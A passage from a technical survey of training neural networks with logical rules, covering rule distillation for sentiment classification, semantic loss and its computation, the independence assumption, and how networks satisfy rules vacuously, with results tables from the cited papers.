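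Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *PERCY*, which tested 40 classifiers, half of them trained with Hu and colleagues' distillation, on sentences with "but" and similar words. They used explanation tools to estimate how much each word contributed to each prediction. A classifier passed on a sentence if its answer was correct and the clause favored by the rule contributed significantly more than the other. No classifier passed on more than 25% of the sentences, distillation made almost no difference, and accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with the pass rate.

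The 25% figure probably underestimates how often these networks rely on clause B. The significance test compares two short lists of words, so a network could rely mainly on clause B and still fail. But the weak correlation supports the narrower point that a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned the rule. For example, a network can classify "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" correctly by counting negative words, which appear in both clauses.

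Pretraining also does not teach all contrast words equally well. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested what 17 language models infer about unfamiliar things from the linking words in a sentence. The models had particular trouble with words that express concession, such as "even though".

### When the rule lowers accuracy

The "but" rule has exceptions, and some sentences have no clear sentiment. Krishna and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to rate each test sentence containing "but" or a negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1), and averaged the scores. They then used a threshold to remove ambiguous sentences. At 0.9, for example, they kept only sentences that averaged above 0.9 or below 0.1, which removed 234 of the 447.

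Projection helped less as the threshold rose, and beyond 0.85 it lowered average accuracy. It therefore helped mainly on sentences that people also found ambiguous. The base network already gets more of the clear sentences right, so projection has fewer errors to correct and is more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. ELMo kept its lead at every threshold. At 0.9, it correctly classified 93.14% of the remaining sentences with "but" or a negation, compared with 87.55% for the base network.

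The crowd ratings also revealed doubtful labels. One review praises the performances of De Niro and McDormand but complains that the story fails to create interest. SST2 labels it positive, while five of the nine workers called it negative and only one called it positive. A network that follows the rule would also call it negative and be marked wrong.

Krishna and colleagues retested only one rule, on one data set with one small network, and did not repeat the experiments on names. In *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020), Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek tried the "but" rule on all three 2016 sentiment data sets. They compared distillation with a cruder method that deletes clause A before the network reads the sentence. The figures below are accuracies on "but" sentences.

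| Data set | Base network | Distillation | Clause A deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 74.0 | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 73.1 | 72.4 | 69.2 |

Deleting clause A did best on film reviews and worst on customer reviews. This could be because someone reviewing a camera may mention a small fault after "but" and still recommend it. The evidence of harm on customer reviews is weak, though, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 6 points either way. The SST2 figures have no intervals, and Hu and colleagues' own test of deleting clause A had shown almost no gain on SST2.

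### Rules and noisy labels

A rule can help more when the labels are unreliable. In *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) adapted the teacher-student method to labels from crowd workers, who often disagree. They also followed the retest's recommendations, averaging results over 50 runs for sentiment and 30 for names and reporting the student and teacher separately.

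Their method repeats three steps:

1. For each training example, combine the network's prediction with the workers' labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. The result is an estimate of the true label.
2. Project this estimate with the rule to get the teacher's probabilities.
3. Train the network on a mixture of the estimate and the teacher's probabilities, and use the same mixture to update the reliability of each worker.

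The rule thus corrects an estimate of the label, whereas Hu and colleagues' rule corrected only the student's prediction. Chen and colleagues also tried a less suitable rule on each task. For sentiment, they replaced "but" with "however". For names, they left out some legitimate tag transitions. For example, the tag for the inside of an organisation's name could follow only the tag for its beginning, which worked against names of three or more words.

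| Method | Sentiment (accuracy) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.47 | 60.11 |
| Student | 78.85 | 62.69 |
| Teacher | 79.22 | 64.06 |
| Student, less suitable rule | 78.79 | 50.71 |
| Teacher, less suitable rule | 78.79 | 1.23 |
| True labels, no rule | 79.26 | 72.98 |

In tagging names, the student kept about two thirds of the teacher's gain, compared with about a sixth for the tag-order rules in 2016. This is probably because the rules improved the training labels. The F1 of the estimated labels rose from 75.28 to 79.14, and a student can learn from better labels even if it never learns the rule.

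The sentiment results look more like those of Krishna and colleagues. When the rule used "however" instead of "but", the student and teacher had identical scores, so the rule probably changed few or no test predictions. This student still beat the network without a rule by 0.32 points, nearly as much as the student trained with "but". Little of the student's gain therefore seems to come from the "but" rule. Applying the "but" rule at prediction time added another 0.37 points.

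The experiments on names also show the risk of relying on projection. With the less suitable rule, the teacher's F1 fell to 1.23, while the student, which had also learned from the workers' labels, still reached 50.71. Even the better rules lowered F1, from 53.89 to 46.77, when Chen and colleagues applied them only at prediction time to a network trained on the workers' majority votes. On sentiment, the same procedure raised accuracy from 78.08% to 78.83%, about the same as the student's.

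### Distilling a rule written in words

Hu and colleagues' method builds the teacher from only the student's predictions and a formula. *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model as the teacher and puts a written rule in its prompt. It trains a copy of the same model, the student, to give the same responses without the rule. The student learns to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the activity of the teacher's internal layers.

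One of Yang and colleagues' rules defined a new arithmetic operation that adds two numbers and then adds one, so 12 and 7 give 20. The training problems used numbers of up to two digits, and a separate test checked whether the rule carried over to numbers of three or four digits. Other rules told the model to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play, or to respond negatively only to certain topics. They ran each experiment with five seeds and found that the method needed fewer examples and generalised better than ordinary training on examples.

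This setup avoids two weaknesses of the "but" experiment. The rule applies to every training example, and the student has to answer without it at test time, so its score measures what training stored in its weights. But the teacher can misapply a written rule, whereas a formula always gives the same result. Where the teacher made mistakes, Yang and colleagues corrected its answers by hand and trained the teacher on the corrections before distillation, so some of what the student learned came from labelled examples.

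## Training networks to output valid paths and rankings

To output a route through a street grid, a network must give an answer for each stretch of street, and one wrong answer can leave a gap in the route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained small networks on routes and rankings with a rule penalty called semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies the rule. The penalty made valid routes ten times as common and valid rankings twenty times as common. The method has no explicit teacher, but for hard rules its gradient is the same as distillation's.

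### From a rule to a probability

Suppose a network has three yes-or-no outputs, a rule requires exactly one to be true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true. Semantic loss treats the outputs as independent and adds up the probabilities of the combinations of outputs that satisfy the rule.

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| only the first is true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
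| only the second is true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| only the third is true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| the rule holds | sum | 0.582 |

The loss is −ln 0.582, or 0.541. In general, with p_i for the probability of output i,

semantic loss = −ln Σ_y ( Π p_i over the true outputs in y × Π (1 − p_i) over the false ones )

where the sum runs over every combination y that satisfies the rule. The loss is zero only when the network is certain to satisfy it. Training adds this term, multiplied by a rule weight, to the ordinary loss.

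Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one, and a rule that just fixes the value of one output must give the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They prove that only this formula and its constant multiples meet all the requirements.

### Why the wording of a rule can matter

Two formulas that permit the same outputs always have the same semantic loss, because the loss depends only on which outputs are permitted. Soft logic can give the two formulas different truth values, because it calculates each value from the formula as written.

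The rule "exactly one of three" shows the difference when the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule can be written as a list of three permitted cases, each with one output true and the other two false. With the Łukasiewicz formulas, the first case has a truth value of 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.4 and the other two have 0, so the rule's truth value is 0.4. The rule can also be written to require that at least one output is true and that no two are true together. Then "at least one" has a value of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, and each condition on a pair also has a value of 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied.

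The second wording gives 1 for any three outputs that sum to 1, even if each is 1/3, so a penalty built from it has no slope there. The semantic loss is 0.811 when each output is 1/3, and it falls as one output moves toward 1 and the others toward 0.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a soft-logic penalty in the style of Hu and colleagues for a digit classifier. One way of writing the rule always gave a value of 1. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not produce a useful signal from it. But the test may have been unfair to soft logic. The first formula printed in their appendix requires exactly two of the three outputs to be true, which gives a constant penalty of 1 whenever the outputs sum to 1. A formula that listed the cases correctly would have given a penalty with a slope wherever the largest output exceeded 0.5.

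### Counting with circuits

Adding up the probabilities of all permitted outputs is called weighted model counting. Listing them soon becomes impractical, because n yes-or-no outputs have 2^n combinations. A 4-by-4 grid of points has 24 edges, so it has about 16.8 million possible sets of edges.

Many rules allow a shortcut. For "exactly one", it is enough to go through the outputs in order, tracking the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has.

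| After output | None true | Exactly one true |
|---|---|---|
| first (0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| second (0.2) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| third (0.1) | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 |

The work now grows in proportion to the number of outputs. A circuit is a general form of this shortcut. Before training, a compiler rewrites the rule as a network of "and" and "or" gates. The inputs to an "and" gate share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied, and the inputs to an "or" gate can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added. The original formula usually lacks these properties. Multiplying and adding directly in the second wording above would give an impossible probability of 2.24. One upward pass through the compiled circuit gives the probability of satisfying the rule, and one downward pass gives its gradient.

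Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that this size can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt show in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that the gradient is as hard to compute as the count. Both are #P-complete, so they are at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, and even an approximation with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard to compute.

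Gradients can also be estimated by random sampling, but this needs samples that satisfy the rule. If only one combination of 24 outputs is valid and the network gives every output a probability of 0.5, only about one sample in 16.8 million is valid. Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit handwritten numbers, sampled gradients began to match the exact ones only after about 700 training steps.

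The limits appear on quite small problems. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) compares methods for learning to judge whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku. Exact semantic loss reached 86.7% accuracy on 4-by-4 grids but timed out on 9-by-9 grids. Two approximate methods finished on the larger grids, but their accuracies on this yes-or-no task were only 53.3% and 59.2%.

One approximation reduces computation by ignoring the dependencies between parts of a calculation. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that it works about as well as other methods on a visual Sudoku task, where all of them recognised close to 99% of the digits. But keeping the dependencies improved learning on arithmetic and a counting task.

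### Semantic loss as distillation

For a hard rule, the teacher of Hu and colleagues gives every forbidden output a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If P is the student's total probability of satisfying the rule, then

q(y) = p(y) / P for permitted outputs, and 0 for the others

In other words, the teacher is the student's distribution conditioned on the rule. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is 1/P for every permitted output, so the KL divergence between teacher and student is

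KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln(1/P) = −ln P

This is the semantic loss. The gradients match too. Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of ln p(y),

∇(−ln P) = −(1/P) · Σ ∇p(y) = −Σ ( p(y)/P ) · ∇ln p(y) = −Σ q(y) · ∇ln p(y)

with each sum over the permitted outputs. The last expression is the gradient of the cross-entropy between the teacher and the student when the teacher is held fixed, which is what the student follows in distillation. Seibt and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of models.

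In the example with three outputs, the teacher gives the permitted cases probabilities of 0.504/0.582, 0.054/0.582 and 0.024/0.582, or 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041. A training step on semantic loss therefore strengthens the answer the network already favours, moving the first output up from 0.7 towards 0.866 and the other two down.

The 2016 student tagger, which learned hard tag-order rules from its teacher, was therefore in effect training on semantic loss, though with different weights. Hu and colleagues reduce the weight of the labels as the imitation weight grows, while Xu and colleagues add the penalty to an unchanged label loss. The two methods differ for soft rules, because the teacher keeps some probability on outputs that break the rule.

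The equivalence also has a practical use. Because the teacher is held fixed, training doesn't have to trace gradients back through the calculation that produced it, so any solver that can compute q can be used. Seibt and colleagues tested this on sums of two 100-digit handwritten numbers, where the rule is easy to compute because each carry affects only the next digit. Training time fell from 36.3 minutes to 8.5, and memory use fell from 90.6 GB to 35.5 GB. Accuracy was similar, at roughly 10%, which is low because one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong. Even a network that reads 99% of digits correctly gets all 200 right only 13% of the time.

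### What semantic loss achieved in 2018

For the route task, Xu and colleagues randomly removed a third of the edges from the 4-by-4 grid. Given the start, the destination and the missing edges, the network had to mark the edges on the shortest path. It learned from 960 labelled examples. The ranking task used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Given a person's order for six kinds, the network predicted the order of the other four. It had 16 outputs, one for each pairing of the four kinds with the four places.

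| Test results (%) | Paths, labels only | Paths, with semantic loss | Rankings, labels only | Rankings, with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output satisfies the rule | 6.99 | 69.89 | 2.72 | 55.28 |
| Whole output correct | 5.62 | 28.51 | 1.01 | 13.59 |
| Single answers correct | 85.91 | 83.14 | 75.78 | 72.43 |

The last row shows why the networks without semantic loss did so badly. In any valid ranking of four items, 12 of the 16 answers are "no". A network that always answers "no" therefore gets 75% of single answers right, almost as many as the network trained on labels alone, but never produces a valid ranking. The ordinary loss encourages "no" answers because "no" is the best single answer wherever "yes" is less than 50% likely. Semantic loss pushes the network to output a complete ranking or path, so it gets more single answers wrong when it picks the wrong one.

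Many of the additional valid outputs were wrong. About 80% of the valid paths were correct without semantic loss, but only 41% were correct with it. The rule, as Xu and colleagues describe it, requires a path from the start to the destination but not the shortest one. In the ranking task, guessing a valid order at random would be right 4.2% of the time, so 13.59% accuracy is well above chance but still low. Even with semantic loss, 30% of paths and 45% of rankings were invalid.

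Xu and colleagues also applied the rule "exactly one of ten" to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had labels for only 100 images and used semantic loss on the unlabelled ones as well. Its accuracy averaged 98.38% over ten seeds, compared with 78.46% for a network trained on the 100 labels alone. With all the labels, accuracy was nearly the same with semantic loss (99.36%) as without it (99.34%). A network that fits its labelled examples almost perfectly already gives one clear answer for each, so the penalty is close to zero.

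The rule contains no information about which digit an image shows. It helps because it pushes the network towards a single digit for each unlabelled image, and the digit the network already rates most likely is usually correct. Penalising uncertainty (the entropy of the output), without any logical rule, raised accuracy to 96.27%, about nine tenths of the gain from the rule. Most of the improvement on MNIST therefore seems to come from more confident predictions. Xu and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to extend the entropy penalty to complex rules like those for paths, where semantic loss still applies.

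### Why independent outputs cannot express doubt

Multiplying the probabilities of single outputs assumes that the outputs are independent for a given input. This assumption makes semantic loss easier to compute but limits what the network can express.

Suppose there are two outputs, exactly one of them is true, and the input does not indicate which one. The correct probability of each permitted combination is then 0.5.

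| First output | Second output | Right belief | Outputs 0.5 and 0.5 | Outputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| true | true | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

No pair of independent outputs can produce the third column. For "both true" to have zero probability, one output must be 0, and for "both false" to have zero probability, the other must be 1. The outputs can therefore only be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, which leaves no uncertainty.

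Training on semantic loss pushes the network to one of these extremes. If the two outputs are a and b, the probability of satisfying the rule is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), and its slope with respect to b is 1 − 2a. If a starts slightly above 0.5, training lowers b, and once b is below 0.5, training raises a. A small random difference at the start can therefore determine which extreme the network reaches.

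Distillation has the same problem. When both outputs are 0.5, the teacher's distribution is exactly right, but a student with independent outputs can match it best only by outputting 0.5 and 0.5 again. The tagger had the same difficulty with the "Washington Post" headline.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Independent outputs reach zero semantic loss only if some of them are completely certain and their values alone guarantee the rule. In the paper's example, a traffic light's red and green lamps are never on together. To reach zero loss, the network has to rule out red or rule out green, although the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The zero-loss solutions are also often isolated from each other, so a network that has settled on the wrong one must pass through higher losses to reach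 the right one.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disagreed in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They rebuilt the traffic light example with images of handwritten digits, where 1 meant a lamp was on and 0 meant it was off. The labels showed only whether each pair of images obeyed the rule. A network with independent outputs learned to read both lamps correctly when the training data included pairs that broke the rule. Without those pairs, it predicted that both lamps were off for every image pair. The researchers concluded that the missing negative examples had caused the bias, and that semantic loss as originally defined includes such examples.

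This answers the criticism for tasks in which the rule is sometimes false. In the path and ranking tasks, the rule holds for every example, so there are no violations to learn from, and Xu and colleagues' definition of semantic loss has no term for them. The network has to learn from the ordinary labels which valid output is correct. Faronius and Dos Martires make the related point that semantic loss is then only an addition to the main loss.

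The reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), used a task in which negative examples don't show which digit is which. Each input is a pair of images showing 0 or 1, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the same labels. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them had swapped the digits. None could represent uncertainty between the two readings, because giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each image would also make both labels equally likely.

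A network with a single softmax over the four combinations could express uncertainty between the possible readings. The researchers trained it to spread its probability evenly over the combinations consistent with each label. It predicted the labels correctly and gave each of the two possible readings a probability of 0.5 when the digits differed. The loss mattered as well as the design, since a similarly flexible model trained on semantic loss alone in the 2024 experiments still drifted towards certainty.

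These experiments suggest that treating outputs as independent does little harm when the data determine every output, but makes a network overconfident when several answers remain possible. Marra and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice that rule-based methods don't have to make, but *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice.

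### Letting outputs depend on each other

The simplest remedy is to mix several networks, each with independent outputs. If one network gives "first but not second" a probability of 1 and another does the same for "second but not first", their average correctly gives each combination a probability of one half. But van Krieken and colleagues show that the number of networks needed can grow exponentially with the number of outputs.

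A network can also predict its outputs one after another, as in the sequential network that Buleshnyi and colleagues tested. The second output can then take the opposite value to the first. However, exact semantic loss is much harder to compute for such networks, which include most language models, so training them on rules requires approximations.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which all the outputs start hidden and the network reveals them over several steps. At each step, the network predicts the hidden outputs independently of each other but takes into account those it has already revealed. In the example with two outputs, the first is true half the time, and the second then takes the opposite value. Each step can still use the methods developed for independent outputs.

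The main test was to find the easiest path across a picture of a 30-by-30 map. The network estimated how hard each square was to cross, and a standard search algorithm computed the path from those estimates. Every path was therefore valid, and the challenge was to make the estimates accurate. The diffusion model found the right path for 97.4% of maps, averaged over ten seeds, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method.

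The diffusion model represented uncertainty better than a network with independent outputs and semantic loss on an addition task where the sums don't fully determine the digits. That network read 42.9% of digits correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 71 percentage points on average. One version of the diffusion model read 71.2% correctly, with an average gap of 4.6 points. On ordinary addition, where the sums do determine the digits, the diffusion model did about as well as existing methods. It is still limited to rules that have a compact circuit or outputs that split into parts with separate feedback.

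Other methods learn direct links between pairs of outputs. Marra and colleagues describe a version that scores each output given the values of the others, which avoids counting all permitted outputs during training. An exact solver then finds the best complete answer at prediction time. In protein design, this approach has allowed training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

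## A digit classifier that satisfies its rule by avoiding it

A handwritten 6 looks like a 9 upside down. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, used this to test whether a network can learn a digit from a rule alone. They removed the labels from every 6 in the MNIST training images and added the rule that if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a 180-degree rotation (P), then the image is a 6 (Q). With either semantic loss or DL2, another rule penalty, the network satisfied the rule on more than 90% of the 6s in the test set but classified essentially none of them as 6s.

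The classifier could satisfy its rule by never classifying a rotated 6 as a 9, just as a network can satisfy the shark rule by never outputting "shark". Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In the table, accuracy covers all ten digits, and the other columns cover only the 6s.

| Training (%) | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
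| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

Without the rule, the network classified about 73% of the rotated 6s as 9, so it already had most of what it needed to apply the rule. DL2 cut this share to 9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which means the network still recognised ordinary 9s. It had apparently learned to tell an upside-down 6 from a real 9, which was useful here only for satisfying the rule.

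### How DL2 turns a rule into a loss

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) reversed the scale of soft logic. A satisfied statement has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the statement gets further from being true.

| Statement | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 has no separate formula for "not" or "if P then Q". It moves "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then reverses the comparison, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". It treats "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) points out.

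DL2 builds rules from comparisons, so it can express requirements that Hu and colleagues' method cannot, such as that the output for one class must exceed the output for another. This also avoids the flat regions of the Łukasiewicz "and". Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the rule is satisfied. But the loss is also zero when an if-then rule is satisfied vacuously, because its "if" part is false, and using a product for "or" makes this the likely outcome.

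Suppose P counts as false when the probability of 9 for the rotated image is at most 0.05, and Q counts as true when the probability of 6 for the upright image is at least 0.95. If a network gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05 respectively, the loss is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 for "not P" and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for Q, and their product is 0.18. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so training pushes towards making P false with a strength of 0.9 and towards making Q true with a strength of 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. As P becomes false, the push towards Q shrinks further, and it disappears once the loss for "not P" is zero.

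The softmax function widens the gap because a small change in a class's score changes its probability p by only p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.19 for the 9 and 0.05 for the 6. The push against P on the scores is therefore about 18 times as strong as the push towards Q. The labels add to the problem. None of them is a 6, so the ordinary loss trains the network never to answer "6".

Semantic loss has a similar bias, although it doesn't multiply losses. If the two readings are independent, the network in the example assigns a probability of 0.75 to P being false and 0.0125 to P and Q both being true. The equivalent teacher removes the forbidden case and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.984 and 0.016. It lowers the probability of 9 for the rotated image from 0.25 to 0.016, but raises the probability of 6 for the upright image only from 0.05 to 0.066.

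### When P should be false

Letting the rule change only Q to prevent this is usually a mistake, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) explains. If the rule is that all ravens are black and a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black, the most likely error is the label "raven", because most objects are neither ravens nor black.

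They tested this on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images, using rules such as "if two images both show a 0, they show the same digit". A network trained without the rules reached 95.0% accuracy. With the Łukasiewicz formula for "if P then Q", accuracy rose to 97.0%. It fell to 90.6% with the Gödel formula, which has the same slope for Q but none for P. The researchers used the true labels of the unlabelled images to check which corrections were right. Weighted by size, 97% of the Łukasiewicz formula's corrections to P were right, compared with 3% of its corrections to Q.

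Vacuous satisfaction is therefore legitimate when P is false for the input. A photograph of a bicycle should satisfy "if it is a shark, it is a fish" by not being a shark, but a 6 should not satisfy the rotation rule by failing to look like a 9. Both cases satisfy their rules equally well, so only labels, other rules or the way the loss spreads its corrections can separate them.

Training can do damage by lowering P on too many examples, even when lowering it is correct for each one. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) examines the common formula 1 − P + P × Q. Its slope with respect to P is −(1 − Q), so an example in which Q is clearly false lowers P at almost full strength, even if P is already close to zero. In a small demonstration, each of four colours was paired with its own shape, so that every blue object was a circle and every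 green one a square. The network was given labels for shape and a single rule, that blue objects are circles. It predicted the colours correctly at first, but training on the many objects that were neither blue nor circular kept lowering its estimate for blue until it stopped predicting blue at all.

He and colleagues reduce this effect by ignoring examples whose loss for a rule is small, or by squaring the losses so that small ones count for less. They tested this on sums in which photographs of ten kinds of object replaced the digits. With one label per kind, accuracy was 19% for the ordinary formula, 68% for semantic loss and 86% for the reweighted loss. On a task with rules like the one about sharks and fish, however, the best version reached 23.6%, compared with 23.0% without rules. They note that the bias may be harmless when the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and training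 is robust.

### Learning which part of the rule should hold

Li and colleagues keep DL2's losses for comparisons but replace the sum and the product with weighted averages:

loss(A or B) = min over τ of [ τ × loss(A) + (1 − τ) × loss(B) ]

loss(A and B) = max over τ of [ τ × loss(A) + (1 − τ) × loss(B) ]

The weight τ lies between 0 and 1. It is a dual variable, which in optimisation means a number that measures how much each part of a problem counts, and the method learns it along with the network. Gradient descent adjusts the weights for "or" to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts the weights for "and" to raise it, so the weight in "and" shifts to whichever part is furthest from being true.

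In the earlier example, weights of 0.5 push equally hard on "not P" and Q, whatever their losses. That removes the 4.5-to-1 bias without favouring Q. Minimising over τ shifts weight to the part with the smaller loss, which in the example is still "not P". The method therefore works only if the loss for Q falls below the loss for "not P" before the weights settle. In the experiment, the weights gradually moved towards Q for images of a 6. The condition was probably met because training on the labelled 9s kept the network reading that shape as 9, which kept the loss for "not P" high.

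Once the weights have settled, the loss for "or" is the smaller of the two losses, and the loss for "and" is the larger. Using the minimum and maximum from the start could leave training stuck. For example, the first part of the rule "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2" is impossible to satisfy. If training starts at v = 0, that part has the smaller loss, 1 against 2, and the slope of its loss is zero, so v never moves. With equal weights, the second part also contributes to the slope, and v rises towards a solution.

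This choice also makes the loss a consistent measure of how far a rule is from being satisfied. Li and colleagues prove that, with settled weights, one rule implies another exactly when the first rule's loss is at least as large as the second's in every case. This consistency matters because training rarely brings the loss to zero. Under DL2, by contrast, the loss can depend on how a rule is worded, as it can in soft logic. For example, DL2 gives "A and A" twice the loss of A.

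The method also replaces the fixed rule weight λ with one that changes during training. The penalty is roughly the squared loss of the rule divided by 2δ², where δ² is the average rule loss at that stage of training. As violations become smaller on average, each remaining one is therefore weighted more heavily.

### Results on other tasks

The researchers tried the method on three further tasks. In the first, a network read handwritten formulas, with the rule that two operators such as + and × cannot appear next to each other. In the second, a network classified photographs from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, with the rule that each group's total probability must be 0 or 1. For the third, they tested the digit networks on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. Each table cell gives accuracy, then satisfaction rate, both averaged over five runs.

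| Task (%) | Labels only | DL2 | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, USPS | 75.4 / 81.1 | 69.9 / 98.8 | 80.2 / 98.8 |
| Formulas, 2% labelled | 57.4 / 64.0 | 62.9 / 57.5 | 65.1 / 82.4 |
| Formulas, 5% labelled | 75.6 / 81.5 | 79.3 / 86.6 | 79.5 / 92.8 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 51.0 / 63.0 | 32.6 / 31.2 | 53.4 / 81.1 |
| Photographs, ResNet50 | 46.6 / 48.5 | 45.3 / 78.4 | 56.0 / 87.2 |
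| Photographs, DenseNet100 | 36.2 / 39.7 | 40.8 / 62.2 | 51.4 / 88.2 |

In the third task, a network predicted the shortest distances between points in a graph, subject to rules such as the triangle inequality. With learned weights, its average error was 1.87 and its rule satisfaction rate was 69.0%, compared with 2.07 and 43.9% with labels only, and 2.68 and 65.3% with DL2. Semantic loss scored 48.7% accuracy and 98.8% satisfaction on USPS, but it required too much computation for the other tasks.

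Learned weights did best or tied for best throughout, but the comparison on photographs is less reliable than it looks in the table. DL2's results with VGG16 varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.7 points for accuracy and 17.9 for satisfaction. Fischer and colleagues had reported that DL2, with nearly the same rule, raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and satisfaction from 74.8% to 90.9%. The networks trained only on labels also used a different optimiser from the rest. Only the digit experiment measured which part of the rule the network satisfied, so the other gains may have little to do with vacuous satisfaction.

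Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of its human-written rules. It also aims for a loss of exactly zero on every rule, and they leave open when that is a good target. Zero loss seems a doubtful target for a rule with real exceptions, such as the one about "but".

### A retest in 2026

The success on the 6s was not repeated when Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran the published code for learned weights on a similar task. Their network recognised none of the 6s. They trained for 5 passes over 10,000 examples, whereas Li and colleagues had trained for 60 passes, so the weights may not have had time to settle. Still, the result suggests that the method does not reliably prevent vacuous satisfaction.

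Takemura and Inoue's method stores logical rules in a matrix. It rewrites the rotation rule as a variable, z, that is true when the rule is broken, which happens when the network classifies the rotated image as 9 but does not classify the upright image as 6. Training compares z with a target of 0. If P is the network's probability that the rotated image is a 9 and Q is its probability that the upright image is a 6, the matrix calculation gives z = max(P − Q, 0), which is 1 minus the Łukasiewicz truth value of "if P then Q".

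The first three columns below come from the task with 6 as the missing digit. The last column comes from a second task, in which 9 was missing and the rule applied in the opposite direction.

| Method (%) | Accuracy | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 | 9 read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned weights | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
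| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.2 |

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement, which they argue forces the network to commit to an answer. This explanation seems incomplete. The alarm is also silent when P and Q are both 0, and the network did stop reading many rotated 6s as 9. NeurASP, an older system with the same kind of link, recognised no 6s at all, and the researchers conclude that the link alone is not enough. The formula for z suggests another reason. Its slopes for P and Q are equal in size, so it does not inherently favour making P false.

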